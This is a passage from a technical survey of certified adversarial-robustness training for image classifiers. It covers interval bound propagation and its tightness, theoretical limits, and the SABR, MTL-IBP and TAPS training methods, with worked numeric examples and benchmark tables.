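where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. IBP adds up $n$ absolute values, so its width grows in proportion to $n$. The true width depends on a sum of $n$ terms with random signs, which grows only with the square root of $n$. For 500 hidden units, the tightness is about 0.056. Depth makes it worse much faster than width does. With $L$ layers, the ratio is at most $T(n)^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$, where $n$ is the smallest hidden width, so six layers of width 500 have a tightness below 0.0002. In a two-layer ReLU network about half of the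 hidden units are inactive, which raises the value by a factor that approaches √2 as the network gets wider.

Rescaling the weights cannot tighten the bounds, because it changes both widths by the same factor. The starting weights of Shi and colleagues stop the boxes from exploding but leave the tightness unchanged. Tightness improves only if training changes the signs of the weights or their relative sizes.

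Mao and colleagues proved, under strong assumptions, that IBP training pushes in this direction. They split the IBP loss of a linear network into the loss at the unperturbed input and the extra loss from the box, and showed that a small gradient step on the extra loss never lowers the tightness. The theorem assumes that the tightness is the same for every pair of input and output, and that a change in the weights has a much smaller relative effect on the true widths than on the IBP widths. If an input radius of 1 gives a true output radius of at most 1, an effect at most a fifth as large is small enough. The second assumption matters most, because if the true widths hardly change with the weights, raising the tightness requires shrinking the IBP box, which also lowers the extra loss. The theorem leaves out the loss at the unperturbed input, and training on that loss may lower the tightness.

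To test the theory on ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues compute the tightness for an infinitely small box, where the pattern of active units cannot change. On a small MNIST network, this value differed from the exact one by at most 0.5% for radii up to the training radius of 0.05, and by 2.2% at twice that radius. IBP training raised the tightness of a small CIFAR-10 network to as much as 0.98, while PGD training barely changed it. IBP-trained networks can therefore come close to satisfying the sign restriction, and their natural accuracy falls as they approach it. Mao and colleagues attribute this fall to the increased tightness. Their experiment is consistent with that explanation but cannot establish it, because they raised the tightness by training at larger radii, which also makes the task harder.

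The theory also implies that networks for IBP training should be wide and only moderately deep. Suppose that images with $d$ pixels vary in only $k$ directions. A layer of width $k$ can then compress and restore the images without loss, but it enlarges a box. For random directions and large $d$, the IBP radius grows by a factor of about $2k/\pi$, and even the best possible box grows by about $\sqrt{2k/\pi}$. With $k = 100$, these factors are 64 and 8. A layer as wide as the input can copy it, in which case the box does not grow.

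Mao and colleagues first trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers. When they instead varied the width of CNN7 from half to 16 times the standard, the share kept rising, though by less and less. They then compared standard and wider networks on test data, using MN-BaB to certify them. On CIFAR-10, doubling the width had these effects:

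| Method and ε | Natural accuracy, standard → double | Certified accuracy, standard → double |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2/255 | 67.93% → 68.06% | 55.85% → 56.18% |
| IBP-R, 2/255 | 78.43% → 80.46% | 60.87% → 62.03% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 79.24% → 79.89% | 62.84% → 63.28% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 47.35% → 47.83% | 34.17% → 33.98% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 50.78% → 51.56% | 34.12% → 34.95% |

IBP-R trains on attacked inputs and uses interval bounds only to discourage unstable ReLUs. Mao and colleagues write that the extra width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but IBP at 8/255 is an exception. Certified accuracy rose in the other four CIFAR-10 comparisons and in all six on MNIST and TinyImageNet, mostly by less than half a percentage point. The effect was much larger on MNIST at 0.1 in a fully connected network with six hidden layers, where widening the layers from 100 to 400 units raised certified accuracy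 from 67.71% to 79.89% and lowered tightness from 0.871 to 0.803. These results agree with the theory, but wider networks can also fit more complicated functions, which alone might explain the gains. Natural accuracy at 8/255 stayed near 50%, so extra width does not remove the main drawback, which is the loss of natural accuracy.

### What IBP can certify in principle

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that networks with tight interval bounds can represent an accurate classifier. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, however small, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose IBP output interval, for every box in the region, matches the function's true range to within the tolerance at both ends.

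Different networks can compute the same function, and IBP may bound some of them more tightly than others. Baader and colleagues give the example of a function that equals 1 up to $x = 0$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $x = 1$, and stays there. Both $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ compute this function. For $x$ between 0 and 2, IBP gives [−1, 2] with the first formula and the exact range, [0, 1], with the second.

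The general proof cuts the function into thin horizontal slices, each at most half the tolerance high. A separate small network represents each slice as a sum of local bumps, which equal 1 on a block of a fine grid and fall to 0 before the neighbouring grid points. Each network clips its sum at 1, so its interval is never wider than the slice's height. For a given box, slices well below the function's range on that box come out as full, and slices well above it come out as empty. Only two slices at each end of the range can add to the error, so the error stays within the tolerance.

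Suppose an accurate network's robustness can be proved only by a complete verifier. The network computes a continuous function, so another network exists that has almost the same outputs and that IBP can certify almost as often. The limits of what IBP can certify therefore don't make the loss of accuracy under IBP training unavoidable, at least if the network can be any size. Baader and colleagues do not establish how large that network must be, and their construction would be far too large for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so even a grid that divides each value's range in two has about $10^{925}$ cells.

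Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, seem to prove the opposite. They take three points on a line, labelling 0 positive and −2 and 2 negative. The points are 2 apart, so a classifier such as $1 - |x|$ can be robust around each of them at every radius below 1. But no ReLU network of any shape lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1.

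The function $1 - |x|$ can be written as the ReLU network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. On the interval from $-r$ to $r$, its true minimum is $1 - r$, but IBP gives a lower bound of $1 - 2r$, so certification at 0 fails once $r$ reaches one half. Other networks do better, but all of them fail at some radius below 1. A network that is robust at every radius below 1 must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it outputs 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network has the same output at two such points, the IBP interval for some box strictly between them contains that output. This box fits into a ball around 0 with a radius below 1, so the IBP interval for that ball also contains 0 and the certificate fails.

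The two theorems are compatible because the impossibility theorem rules out only a single network that works for every radius below 1, so each radius can still have its own network. For a radius of 0.99, a continuous function can equal 1 up to a distance of 0.99 from the middle point and −1 from a distance of 1.01 onwards. By the approximation theorem with a tolerance of 0.5, some network approximates this function closely enough for IBP to certify all three points. For a radius of 0.999, a steeper function and another network suffice.

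Mirman and colleagues say their result explains the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. This claim goes further than the theorem, because benchmarks fix one radius and don't require certificates right up to the point where two classes meet. They also prove a limit at a fixed radius for networks with one hidden layer. If points with alternating labels lie 2 apart on a line, no such network lets IBP certify $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more of them at a radius of α, for any α up to 1. At a radius of 0.5, for example, IBP can't certify nine points. Once a ReLU switches on along the line, it stays on, so the interval error from each bend carries over to later points. Deeper networks avoid this limit. Mirman and colleagues cite a proof by Zi Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues that two hidden layers are enough for IBP-certifiable approximation, and CNN7 has six. Wang and colleagues also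 proved that turning an arbitrary network into one that IBP can certify is NP-hard, so a suitable network may exist but be too hard to compute.

### Why tighter bounds often train worse

Whether gradient descent can find a good network is a separate question. According to Mao and colleagues, Yihan Wang and others proved in 2022 that IBP training reaches a global optimum of the IBP loss with high probability if the network is wide enough. But a network can minimise this loss and still classify unperturbed inputs poorly.

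Training on tighter bounds often fails to solve this problem, and Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) explain why in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They compared several relaxations, which are rules that replace each ReLU with something easier to bound. They measured the tightness of each relaxation by plotting the share of images it could certify on one ordinarily trained MNIST network against the perturbation radius, then taking the area under the curve. This measure is unrelated to propagation tightness. They then trained the same architecture with each relaxation and measured certified accuracy at ε = 0.3.

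| Relaxation | Area under the curve | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, linear bounds throughout training | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Ranking the relaxations by certified accuracy after training almost exactly reverses their ranking by tightness. The result for hBox is especially puzzling, because hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network. It treats unstable ReLUs as IBP does but keeps track of how all other units depend on each other. With the weights that are best for IBP, hBox certifies at least as many images as IBP does, so its best achievable result cannot be worse. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that the problem is in the optimisation, because gradient descent finds worse weights when it follows the tighter bound.

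They attribute this to two properties of the loss, continuity and sensitivity. CROWN's loss can jump because its lower line for an unstable ReLU with an input between $l$ and $u$ has slope 0 if $u$ is at most $-l$, and slope 1 otherwise. If $l$ is −1 and a small change in the weights moves $u$ from 0.99 to 1.01, the line switches and the smallest output it allows falls from 0 to −1. A gradient computed just before the switch doesn't reflect the jump. CROWN-IBP has the same problem when it relies on linear bounds throughout. In hBox, the loss jumps when a stable ReLU becomes unstable and its links to other units disappear. IBP never tracks those links, so its loss stays continuous.

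DeepZ avoids such jumps by using two parallel lines of slope $u/(u-l)$, which changes gradually. But $l$ and $u$ depend on the weights and slopes of all earlier layers, so a small change in one weight can alter the bound in a strongly non-linear way. Jovanović and colleagues call this sensitivity. IBP does well on both continuity and sensitivity, and they find the same pattern across several datasets and architectures. When they modified existing relaxations to remove one flaw at a time, they often made another property worse.

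Comparing relaxations can support this account only indirectly, because they differ in several ways at once. The paradox also has exceptions. For example, Zhang and colleagues did better with linear bounds on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The paradox concerns certified accuracy, and is relevant to the lost natural accuracy only because it explains why researchers kept training on bounds as loose as IBP's.

A more direct test is to keep the relaxation and change only the loss surface. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) does this by averaging the loss over random Gaussian changes to the weights:

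$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[L(\theta + \sigma z)\big]$$

Averaging the loss turns a jump into a slope. If the loss jumps from 0 to 1 as a weight passes zero, its gradient is zero on both sides, so gradient descent does not move the weight. With σ = 0.1, the averaged loss rises smoothly, with a slope of about 4 at the former jump, so a gradient step can move the weight towards the lower loss. A larger σ gives a usable gradient further from the jump but blurs the loss more.

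The method has two versions, PGPE and RGS. PGPE needs only the value of the loss at randomly changed weights, so it works even with relaxations that have no usable gradient. RGS uses gradients and takes much less compute. Combined with tight relaxations, they outperformed the best earlier methods in many settings when all methods used the same network architecture. This supports the view that the shape of the loss surface had limited how well tighter bounds worked in training.

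## SABR and MTL-IBP: between an attack and an interval bound

SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), introduced by Müller and colleagues, applies IBP's arithmetic, which gives a loss that trains well, to a smaller region. It first runs an attack to find a perturbed input with a high loss, then passes a small box around that input through the network instead of the whole ball. The resulting loss is usually far below the IBP loss. It is unsound because it can fall below the worst-case loss. MTL-IBP, a later and simpler method, takes a weighted average of an attack loss and the IBP loss.

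### The algorithm

The size of the small box depends on the subselection ratio λ, a number between 0 and 1 that the experimenter fixes before training. Each training image $x$ then goes through five steps:

1. Run a PGD attack over the whole ball and call the point it finds $x^*$.
2. Set the radius of the small box to $\tau = \lambda\varepsilon$.
3. Move $x^*$ inwards, if necessary, to a point $x'$ around which a box of radius τ fits into the ball.
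4. Pass the box with centre $x'$ and radius τ through the network with IBP, which gives an upper bound on every margin.
5. Insert these bounds into the cross-entropy loss and update the weights.

Step 3 is a projection, and for an ℓ∞ ball it only means clipping each coordinate:

$$x'_j = \min\big(\max(x^*_j,\; x_j - (\varepsilon - \tau)),\; x_j + (\varepsilon - \tau)\big)$$

Clipping moves a coordinate by at most τ, so the small box always contains the attacked point, often at a corner. The SABR loss is therefore never below the loss at that point. It is also never above the IBP loss, because the IBP bound on the loss is never higher for a box than for a larger box that contains it.

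At λ = 1, SABR is the same as IBP training, because τ equals ε, the clipping moves the centre back to $x$, and the small box covers the whole ball. As λ approaches 0, the box shrinks to the attacked point and SABR turns into adversarial training.

Müller and colleagues use eight attack steps from a random starting point. The first four steps are ε/2 each, together enough to cross the whole ball, and the later ones are much smaller. Where the ball would extend past the valid range of pixel values, they cut it off and shrink the small box to match, so a black pixel gets an interval half as wide as usual. Since λ stays constant while ε increases during training, the small box grows along with the ball.

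SABR uses a single small box because covering the whole ball would take too many. With λ = 0.1, each coordinate needs ten intervals, so a CIFAR-10 image would need $10^{3072}$ boxes. Earlier researchers did split the attacker's options this way for stickers placed on an image and for geometric changes such as rotation, but Müller and colleagues point out that in those cases the number of pieces grows at most linearly with the size of the input.

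### An accuracy term and a robustness term

Each margin bound is the centre of an interval plus its radius, so the SABR loss is

$$L_{\text{SABR}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{\,c_i + \delta_i}\Big)$$

Müller and colleagues call $c_i$ the accuracy term. It is roughly the margin at $x'$, the centre of the small box, so lowering it helps the network classify an attacked image correctly. The robustness term $\delta_i$ covers the rest of the box and the error that IBP adds. A smaller box reduces the robustness term, so training can improve accuracy more freely.

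The example network from the section on IBP training shows both terms. Its inputs run from −1 to 1, so ε = 1, and its only margin is

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1/2) - 2.8$$

with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Suppose the attack finds the true worst case, (1, −1), where the margin is −0.8. With λ = 0.5 the small box has radius 0.5, so its centre moves to (0.5, −0.5) and the box is [0, 1] by [−1, 0]. On this box, $x_1 + x_2$ lies between −1 and 1 and $x_1 - x_2$ between 0 and 2. After the ReLU, $h_1$ lies in [0, 1] and $h_2$ in [0, 2], so $h_1 + h_2$ is at most 3, and $h_1/2$ is at least 0. The margin bound is 3 − 0 − 2.8 = 0.2.

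| λ | Small box | Centre | Radius | Margin bound | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (IBP) | [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] | −1.30 | 2.50 | 1.2 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | [0, 1] × [−1, 0] | −1.55 | 1.75 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | [0.8, 1] × [−1, −0.8] | −0.95 | 0.35 | −0.6 | 0.44 |
| near 0 (attack) | the point (1, −1) | −0.80 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.37 |

For this attacked point, the bound is $2\lambda - 0.8$, which is negative when λ is below 0.4. The true worst-case loss is 0.37, so setting λ = 0.5 removes more than half of the excess in the IBP loss.

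The split into two terms is only approximate. At (0.5, −0.5) the margin is −1.8, but the centre of the IBP interval is −1.55. The difference comes from an unstable ReLU, which cuts off the negative part of an interval and so shifts its centre. Müller and colleagues accept this approximation because few ReLUs are unstable in certifiably trained networks. The example also understates the benefit of small boxes. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 makes the radius about seven times smaller here, but the box-growth theorem and the measurements behind it suggest a more than tenfold reduction in certifiably trained networks.

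### ReLU shrinking

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues further reduced the loss by changing the interval rule for unstable ReLUs. If an unstable ReLU's input lies between $l$ and $u$, ordinary IBP gives the output interval $[0, u]$. They replaced this with $[0, 0.8u]$ and kept the usual rule for stable ReLUs. The reduction compounds because the smaller interval enters the next layer, where further unstable ReLUs may shrink it again.

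A shrunken interval leaves out values that the unit can take, so the loss may be too low even for the small box. In the example with λ = 0.1, $x_1 + x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its ReLU is unstable. Shrinking lowers the upper end of $h_1$ from 0.2 to 0.16 and the margin bound from −0.60 to −0.64, which is still above the true maximum of −0.8.

Later papers describe the technique differently. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues write that it shrinks the output box of every ReLU, and Kaulen and colleagues also describe a constant factor at each activation. This version would shrink the boxes much more. In the example, it would also reduce the larger term, $h_2$, and the bound would fall to −1.39. The margin at the attacked point is −0.8, so the loss would no longer stay above the attack loss.

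### When the small box misses the worst case

SABR without shrinking is sound on the example as long as the attack ends at (1, −1), because the small box then contains the worst perturbation. But an attack can end elsewhere. Suppose it starts at a point where $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$ and their sum is positive. There $h_2$ is zero and the margin is

$$m = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} - 2.8$$

This rises with both inputs, so the attack increases both until it reaches (1, 1), where the margin is −1.8. Neither input can increase further, and the gradient does not point toward the higher margin at (1, −1). A quarter of all starting points lie in this region.

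With λ = 0.1, the small box is now [0.8, 1] in both coordinates. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 1.6 and 2, and the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Therefore $h_1 + h_2$ is at most 2.2, $h_1/2$ is at least 0.8, and the margin bound is 2.2 − 0.8 − 2.8 = −1.4. This bound holds for the small box but not for the ball, where the margin reaches −0.8. The SABR loss is 0.22, below the worst-case loss of 0.37. A larger box would have compensated for the attack ending at the wrong corner, since the bound is at least −0.8 for λ ≥ 0.25.

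Müller and colleagues acknowledge that SABR's loss is unsound, and they measured how far its bounds are from the exact worst-case margins. They trained networks on MNIST at ε = 0.1 with two convolutional layers and one linear layer. These networks were small enough for a mixed-integer solver to find the exact margins on 100 test images. For the network trained with SABR, IBP's bounds were fairly loose. SABR's bounds at λ = 0.1 were generally closer to the exact margins than either IBP's bounds or the values from an attack, although they often missed the true worst case. The attack in this comparison used 50 steps and three restarts for each wrong class, which made it much stronger than the one SABR uses. The result may not hold for CNN7, where IBP's errors build up over more layers and nobody can compute the exact margins.

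### Why the certificates remain valid

The training loss only affects which weights are chosen. Certification happens after training, when a sound verifier bounds the margins over the entire ball. Its proof does not use λ, the attack or the small box, so it holds regardless of how the weights were obtained.

If the constant in the example is −1.8 instead of −2.8, every margin rises by 1, so the true maximum is 0.2 and the network is not robust. If the attack ends at (1, 1), SABR's bound is −0.4, which is too low, and the loss is 0.51. An IBP loss of 0.51 would certify the input because it is below ln 2. A sound verifier will still not certify this input, because no valid upper bound for the ball can be below 0.2. An unsound loss can therefore leave weaknesses in the network and lower its certified accuracy, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

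With SABR, a low training loss no longer proves robustness, so certification needs a separate, stronger verifier. Interval bounds over the whole ball are too loose to replace it because the network was not trained on them, which is why they gave the SABR network low certified accuracy in the first section.

### Expressive losses

SABR needs an attack, a projection and a bound on a shifted box to get a value between the attack loss and the IBP loss. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, argued that much simpler formulas do the job equally well. What matters, in their view, is that a single parameter can move the loss all the way from one to the other. They call such a family of losses expressive. Let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the loss at the attacked point and $L_\alpha$ a loss that depends on a parameter α between 0 and 1.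 The family is expressive if it meets three conditions:

- $L_{\text{adv}} \le L_\alpha \le L_{\text{IBP}}$ for every α
- $L_\alpha$ is continuous in α and increases with it
- $L_0 = L_{\text{adv}}$ and $L_1 = L_{\text{IBP}}$

The definition allows other bounds in place of IBP's, but De Palma and colleagues use IBP throughout.

"Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations" proves that SABR is expressive, with λ in the role of α. The small box for a given λ contains the boxes for all smaller values, so the bounds can only rise as λ grows. The corners of the box change continuously with λ, and so do the IBP bounds computed from them. The proof assumes ordinary interval rules, so it doesn't cover ReLU shrinking.

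### Three ways to mix

MTL-IBP mixes the two losses directly:

$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}$$

MTL stands for multi-task learning, which means training one network for several goals at once. Here the goals are to withstand the attack and to have low interval bounds. The formula resembles the mixture that Gowal and colleagues used for IBP, but the first loss is computed on an attacked image instead of the unperturbed one, and α stays constant instead of following a schedule.

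CC-IBP, short for convex combination, averages the margins before they enter the loss:

$$L_{\text{CC}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{(1-\alpha)\, m_i(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, \bar m_i}\Big)$$

Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which puts α into the exponents:

$$L_{\text{Exp}} = L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

The CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP losses are all expressive. For the same α, the MTL-IBP loss is at least as large as the other two. It is at least the CC-IBP loss because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins, so the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. It is at least the Exp-IBP loss because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean.

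On the example network, with the attack at (1, −1), the losses are as follows:

| α or λ | SABR | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

SABR and CC-IBP agree here. Both add a term to the margin at the attacked point. CC-IBP takes the gap between that margin and the IBP bound for the whole ball, which is 2.0 in the example, and multiplies it by α. SABR gets a smaller gap by shrinking the box. In this example SABR's gap is exactly $2\lambda$, which equals CC-IBP's scaled gap when α = λ, but the two generally differ. If the attack ends at (1, 1) and both parameters are 0.1, the margin bound is −1.4 with SABR and −1.5 with CC-IBP. Both are below the true maximum, so mixing is also unsound when the attack is poor. The MTL-IBP loss in that case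 is 0.28, which is also below the worst-case loss of 0.37.

The formulas differ most on inputs that withstand the attack easily but have loose bounds. Suppose the only wrong class has a margin of −10 at the attacked point and an IBP bound of 5. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP averages these to −8.5, which gives a loss of about 0.0002, and the Exp-IBP loss is similarly small. The MTL-IBP loss is 0.5, nearly all of it from the bound. MTL-IBP therefore keeps pushing the network to tighten its bounds on such inputs, while the other two almost ignore them. De Palma and colleagues make the same point about CC-IBP and MTL-IBP in general terms, and it fits the smaller values of α that they chose for MTL-IBP on most benchmarks:

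| Dataset and ε | SABR, λ | CC-IBP, α | MTL-IBP, α | Exp-IBP, α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.08 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The SABR values come from Müller and colleagues. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, every method gives the bound more weight at the larger radius. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the best value also depends on the verifier, because a less precise verifier needs a network with tighter bounds, which requires a larger α.

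In most settings, the mixtures use an attack with a single step, long enough to push the image to the edge of the ball. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they use eight steps and an attack radius of 4.2/255, while IBP still encloses the ball of radius 2/255. Like ReLU shrinking, the wider radius is meant to give the attack more influence on the loss. But an attacked point outside the ball can have a higher loss than IBP's bound for the ball, so the first condition for an expressive loss may fail. On this benchmark, the tuned results of both SABR and the mixtures therefore come from versions that the definition doesn't strictly cover.

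### The case for a plain mixture

If a training loss is effective because it is expressive, a plain mixture should do as well as SABR. De Palma and colleagues found that all three of their mixtures matched or beat the published results of SABR and similar methods on CIFAR-10, and clearly beat them on TinyImageNet. When they tuned SABR themselves on TinyImageNet and a reduced version of ImageNet, its results came close to those of the mixtures. The lead over the published SABR figures therefore seems to come largely from tuning. Small boxes do not appear to have a clear advantage over averaging, which is simpler to implement and explain.

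"Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations" questions the usual rationale for SABR, that a closer approximation of the worst-case loss trains a better network. In its experiments with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, the parameter value that gave the best network was not necessarily the one that gave the closest approximation.

However, a plain mixture needs a good training procedure. Fan and Li had already tried an equal mixture of attack loss and IBP loss in 2021, as a baseline for a more complicated method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals certified 26.22% of the test images for that baseline and 34.61% for MTL-IBP at the same α of 0.5. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to Fan and Li's stage-by-stage training and to MTL-IBP's use of the starting weights and penalties from Shi and colleagues.

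The evidence that expressivity itself is the cause is weaker. De Palma and colleagues took results for methods without such a parameter from the literature, so those methods did not get the same tuning. The definition of expressivity specifies only the two ends of the range and the direction of change between them, so two expressive losses can treat the same input very differently, as in the example with margins of −10 and 5. When Kaulen and colleagues later searched over many settings for each method, SABR tended to do better where natural accuracy was high and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high, which suggests that the form of the loss still matters somewhat.

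## TAPS and STAPS: intervals first, then an attack inside the network

SABR lowers the IBP loss by shrinking the box, and MTL-IBP by giving the box's bounds less weight, but both still pass intervals through every layer. TAPS (training via adversarial propagation through subnetworks) passes intervals only as far as a hidden layer to get a box containing that layer's values, then attacks the rest of the network from within that box. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS and STAPS, a variant that starts from SABR's small box.

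### From a box to a latent attack

TAPS cuts the network at a hidden layer. The layers before the cut are the feature extractor. The layers after it are the classifier, which computes the class scores from the hidden values. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Pass the whole ball of radius ε through the feature extractor with IBP, which gives a box for the hidden values.
2. For each wrong class, run a PGD attack inside this box to find hidden values that make the class's margin as high as possible.
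3. Insert the margins found into the cross-entropy, which gives the TAPS loss.
4. Continue the intervals through the classifier to get the ordinary IBP loss.
5. Multiply the two losses and update the weights of both parts.

The attack in step 2 is a latent attack, because it changes hidden ("latent") values instead of pixels.

The largest margin over the box is a valid upper bound on the true largest margin, but it is usually too high because the box also contains unreachable combinations of hidden values. The latent attack may err in the opposite direction by stopping below the largest margin in the box. Mao and colleagues designed TAPS so that the two errors partly cancel. They need not be equal, because the first depends on how loose the intervals are in the feature extractor and the second on how hard the classifier is to attack. The TAPS loss can therefore be above or below the worst-case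 loss.

The example network shows the first error on its own. If we cut it after $h_1$ and $h_2$, IBP gives each of them the interval [0, 2], and the margin over this box is, as before,

$$m = \tfrac12 h_1 + h_2 - 2.8$$

This rises with both values, so the attack moves to the unreachable corner (2, 2), where the margin is 0.2. The IBP bound is 1.2 and the true maximum is −0.8. TAPS therefore removes the error of 1.0 that intervals introduce after the cut, but keeps the error of 1.0 that they introduce before it.

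In this network the attack finds the exact maximum over the box, so it has no error to offset the feature extractor's. In a deeper classifier, an attack may stop before reaching the box's maximum. If it stopped at (1.2, 1.4), it would happen to return the network's true maximum of −0.8, and if it stopped at (1, 1), it would return −1.3, which is too low.

The position of the cut determines how much of the network the intervals cover. If the classifier contains no ReLU, the margin is linear in the hidden values and its maximum over the box is the IBP bound, so TAPS equals IBP. If the classifier is the whole network, the latent attack is an ordinary attack on the image. With perfect attacks, moving the cut to a later layer could never lower the loss, because each further interval step can only enlarge the region. The cut therefore acts much like λ in SABR, but it moves in coarse steps because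 CNN7 has only six ReLU layers.

The latent attacks begin only after ε has reached its target. Until then, Mao and colleagues train with the IBP loss and the penalties of Shi and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, this first phase takes 80 of the 160 epochs.

### The gradient connector

In IBP, every bound is a formula in the weights, so we can differentiate the loss with respect to them directly. In TAPS, the classifier receives a point $\hat z$ found by searching a box that depends on the feature extractor's weights. The classifier's weights get a gradient in the usual way. The feature extractor's weights affect the loss only through the box, so training them requires a rule for how $\hat z$ moves when the box changes.

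Let $l_i$ and $u_i$ be the lower and upper ends of the box in coordinate $i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dL}{dl_i} = \sum_j \frac{dL}{d\hat z_j}\,\frac{\partial \hat z_j}{\partial l_i}$$

Most of these terms vanish. A PGD step moves each coordinate separately and clips it to its own interval. In a single-step attack, the ends of one interval therefore don't affect the other coordinates, except possibly through the starting point. With several steps they can, because clipping one coordinate changes the gradient used in the next step. Mao and colleagues ignore this effect and keep only the term with $j = i$. They then choose a value for $\partial \hat z_i / \partial l_i$ and another for the derivative with respect to the upper end, and call this choice the gradient connector.

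The binary connector sets the value to 1 if the attack ended at that end of the interval and to 0 otherwise. These values come from differentiating the clipping. But attacks often end inside the box in some coordinates, and the feature extractor then gets no gradient from those coordinates. The rule is also unstable. Suppose the loss along one coordinate peaks at −0.5. If the interval is [−0.5, 0], the attack ends at the lower end and the connector passes on the full gradient. Widening the interval slightly to [−0.51, 0] leaves the attack at the same point, but that point is now inside the interval, so the connector passes on no gradient.

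The linear connector avoids the jump by using the point's relative position:

$$\frac{\partial \hat z_i}{\partial l_i} = \frac{u_i - \hat z_i}{u_i - l_i}$$

This would be the exact derivative if the point kept its relative position as the interval changed. But a point very close to the upper end still passes some gradient to the lower end, even though moving the lower end would hardly affect where the attack stops.

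Mao and colleagues therefore use a rectified linear connector, which cuts off the influence of an end once the point is far enough away:

$$\frac{\partial \hat z_i}{\partial l_i} = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\hat z_i - l_i}{c\,(u_i - l_i)}\Big)$$

The formula for the upper end is the mirror image, with $u_i - \hat z_i$ in the numerator. The constant $c$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $c = 1$ gives the linear connector, and as $c$ approaches 0 the formula becomes the binary one. Points near the middle of the interval pass no gradient to either end when $c$ is below 0.5, and pass gradient to both ends when it is above 0.5. Mao and colleagues set $c = 0.5$, so that every point except the exact midpoint passes its gradient only to the nearer end. This value also gave the best fit when they varied $c$.

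For the interval [0, 2], the three rules give these values for the lower and upper ends:

| Attack ends at | Binary | Linear | Rectified, $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 1.9 | 0 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0 and 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

If an interval has zero width, the connector assigns 0.5 to each end. The two halves add up to 1, so the gradient passes through as it would in ordinary training.

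On the example network, the attack ends at (2, 2), and the connector passes the full gradient to both upper ends. Lowering the upper end of $h_2$ by a small amount lowers the TAPS margin by the same amount. Lowering the upper end of $h_1$ has half that effect, because a smaller $h_1$ also reduces the term that the network subtracts. The IBP bound treats the two terms separately, so it falls by the full amount in both cases. TAPS therefore gives the upper end of $h_1$ a smaller gradient than IBP does, which matches the smaller effect of $h_1$ on the classifier's output.

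These values are chosen to replace a derivative that is not well defined, so the resulting update may not be the steepest way to lower the TAPS loss. They let both parts of the network learn at once. The feature extractor learns to produce small boxes where the classifier is vulnerable, and the classifier learns to correctly classify the unreachable points that remain in them.

### One attack for each wrong class

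An ordinary PGD attack maximises the cross-entropy, which combines all margins in one number. The point with the highest cross-entropy can be one that the network classifies correctly, even if the box contains points that it misclassifies. Suppose there are two wrong classes and the highest cross-entropy in the box is at point A:

| Hidden values | Margin of class 1 | Margin of class 2 | Cross-entropy |
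|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.03 |
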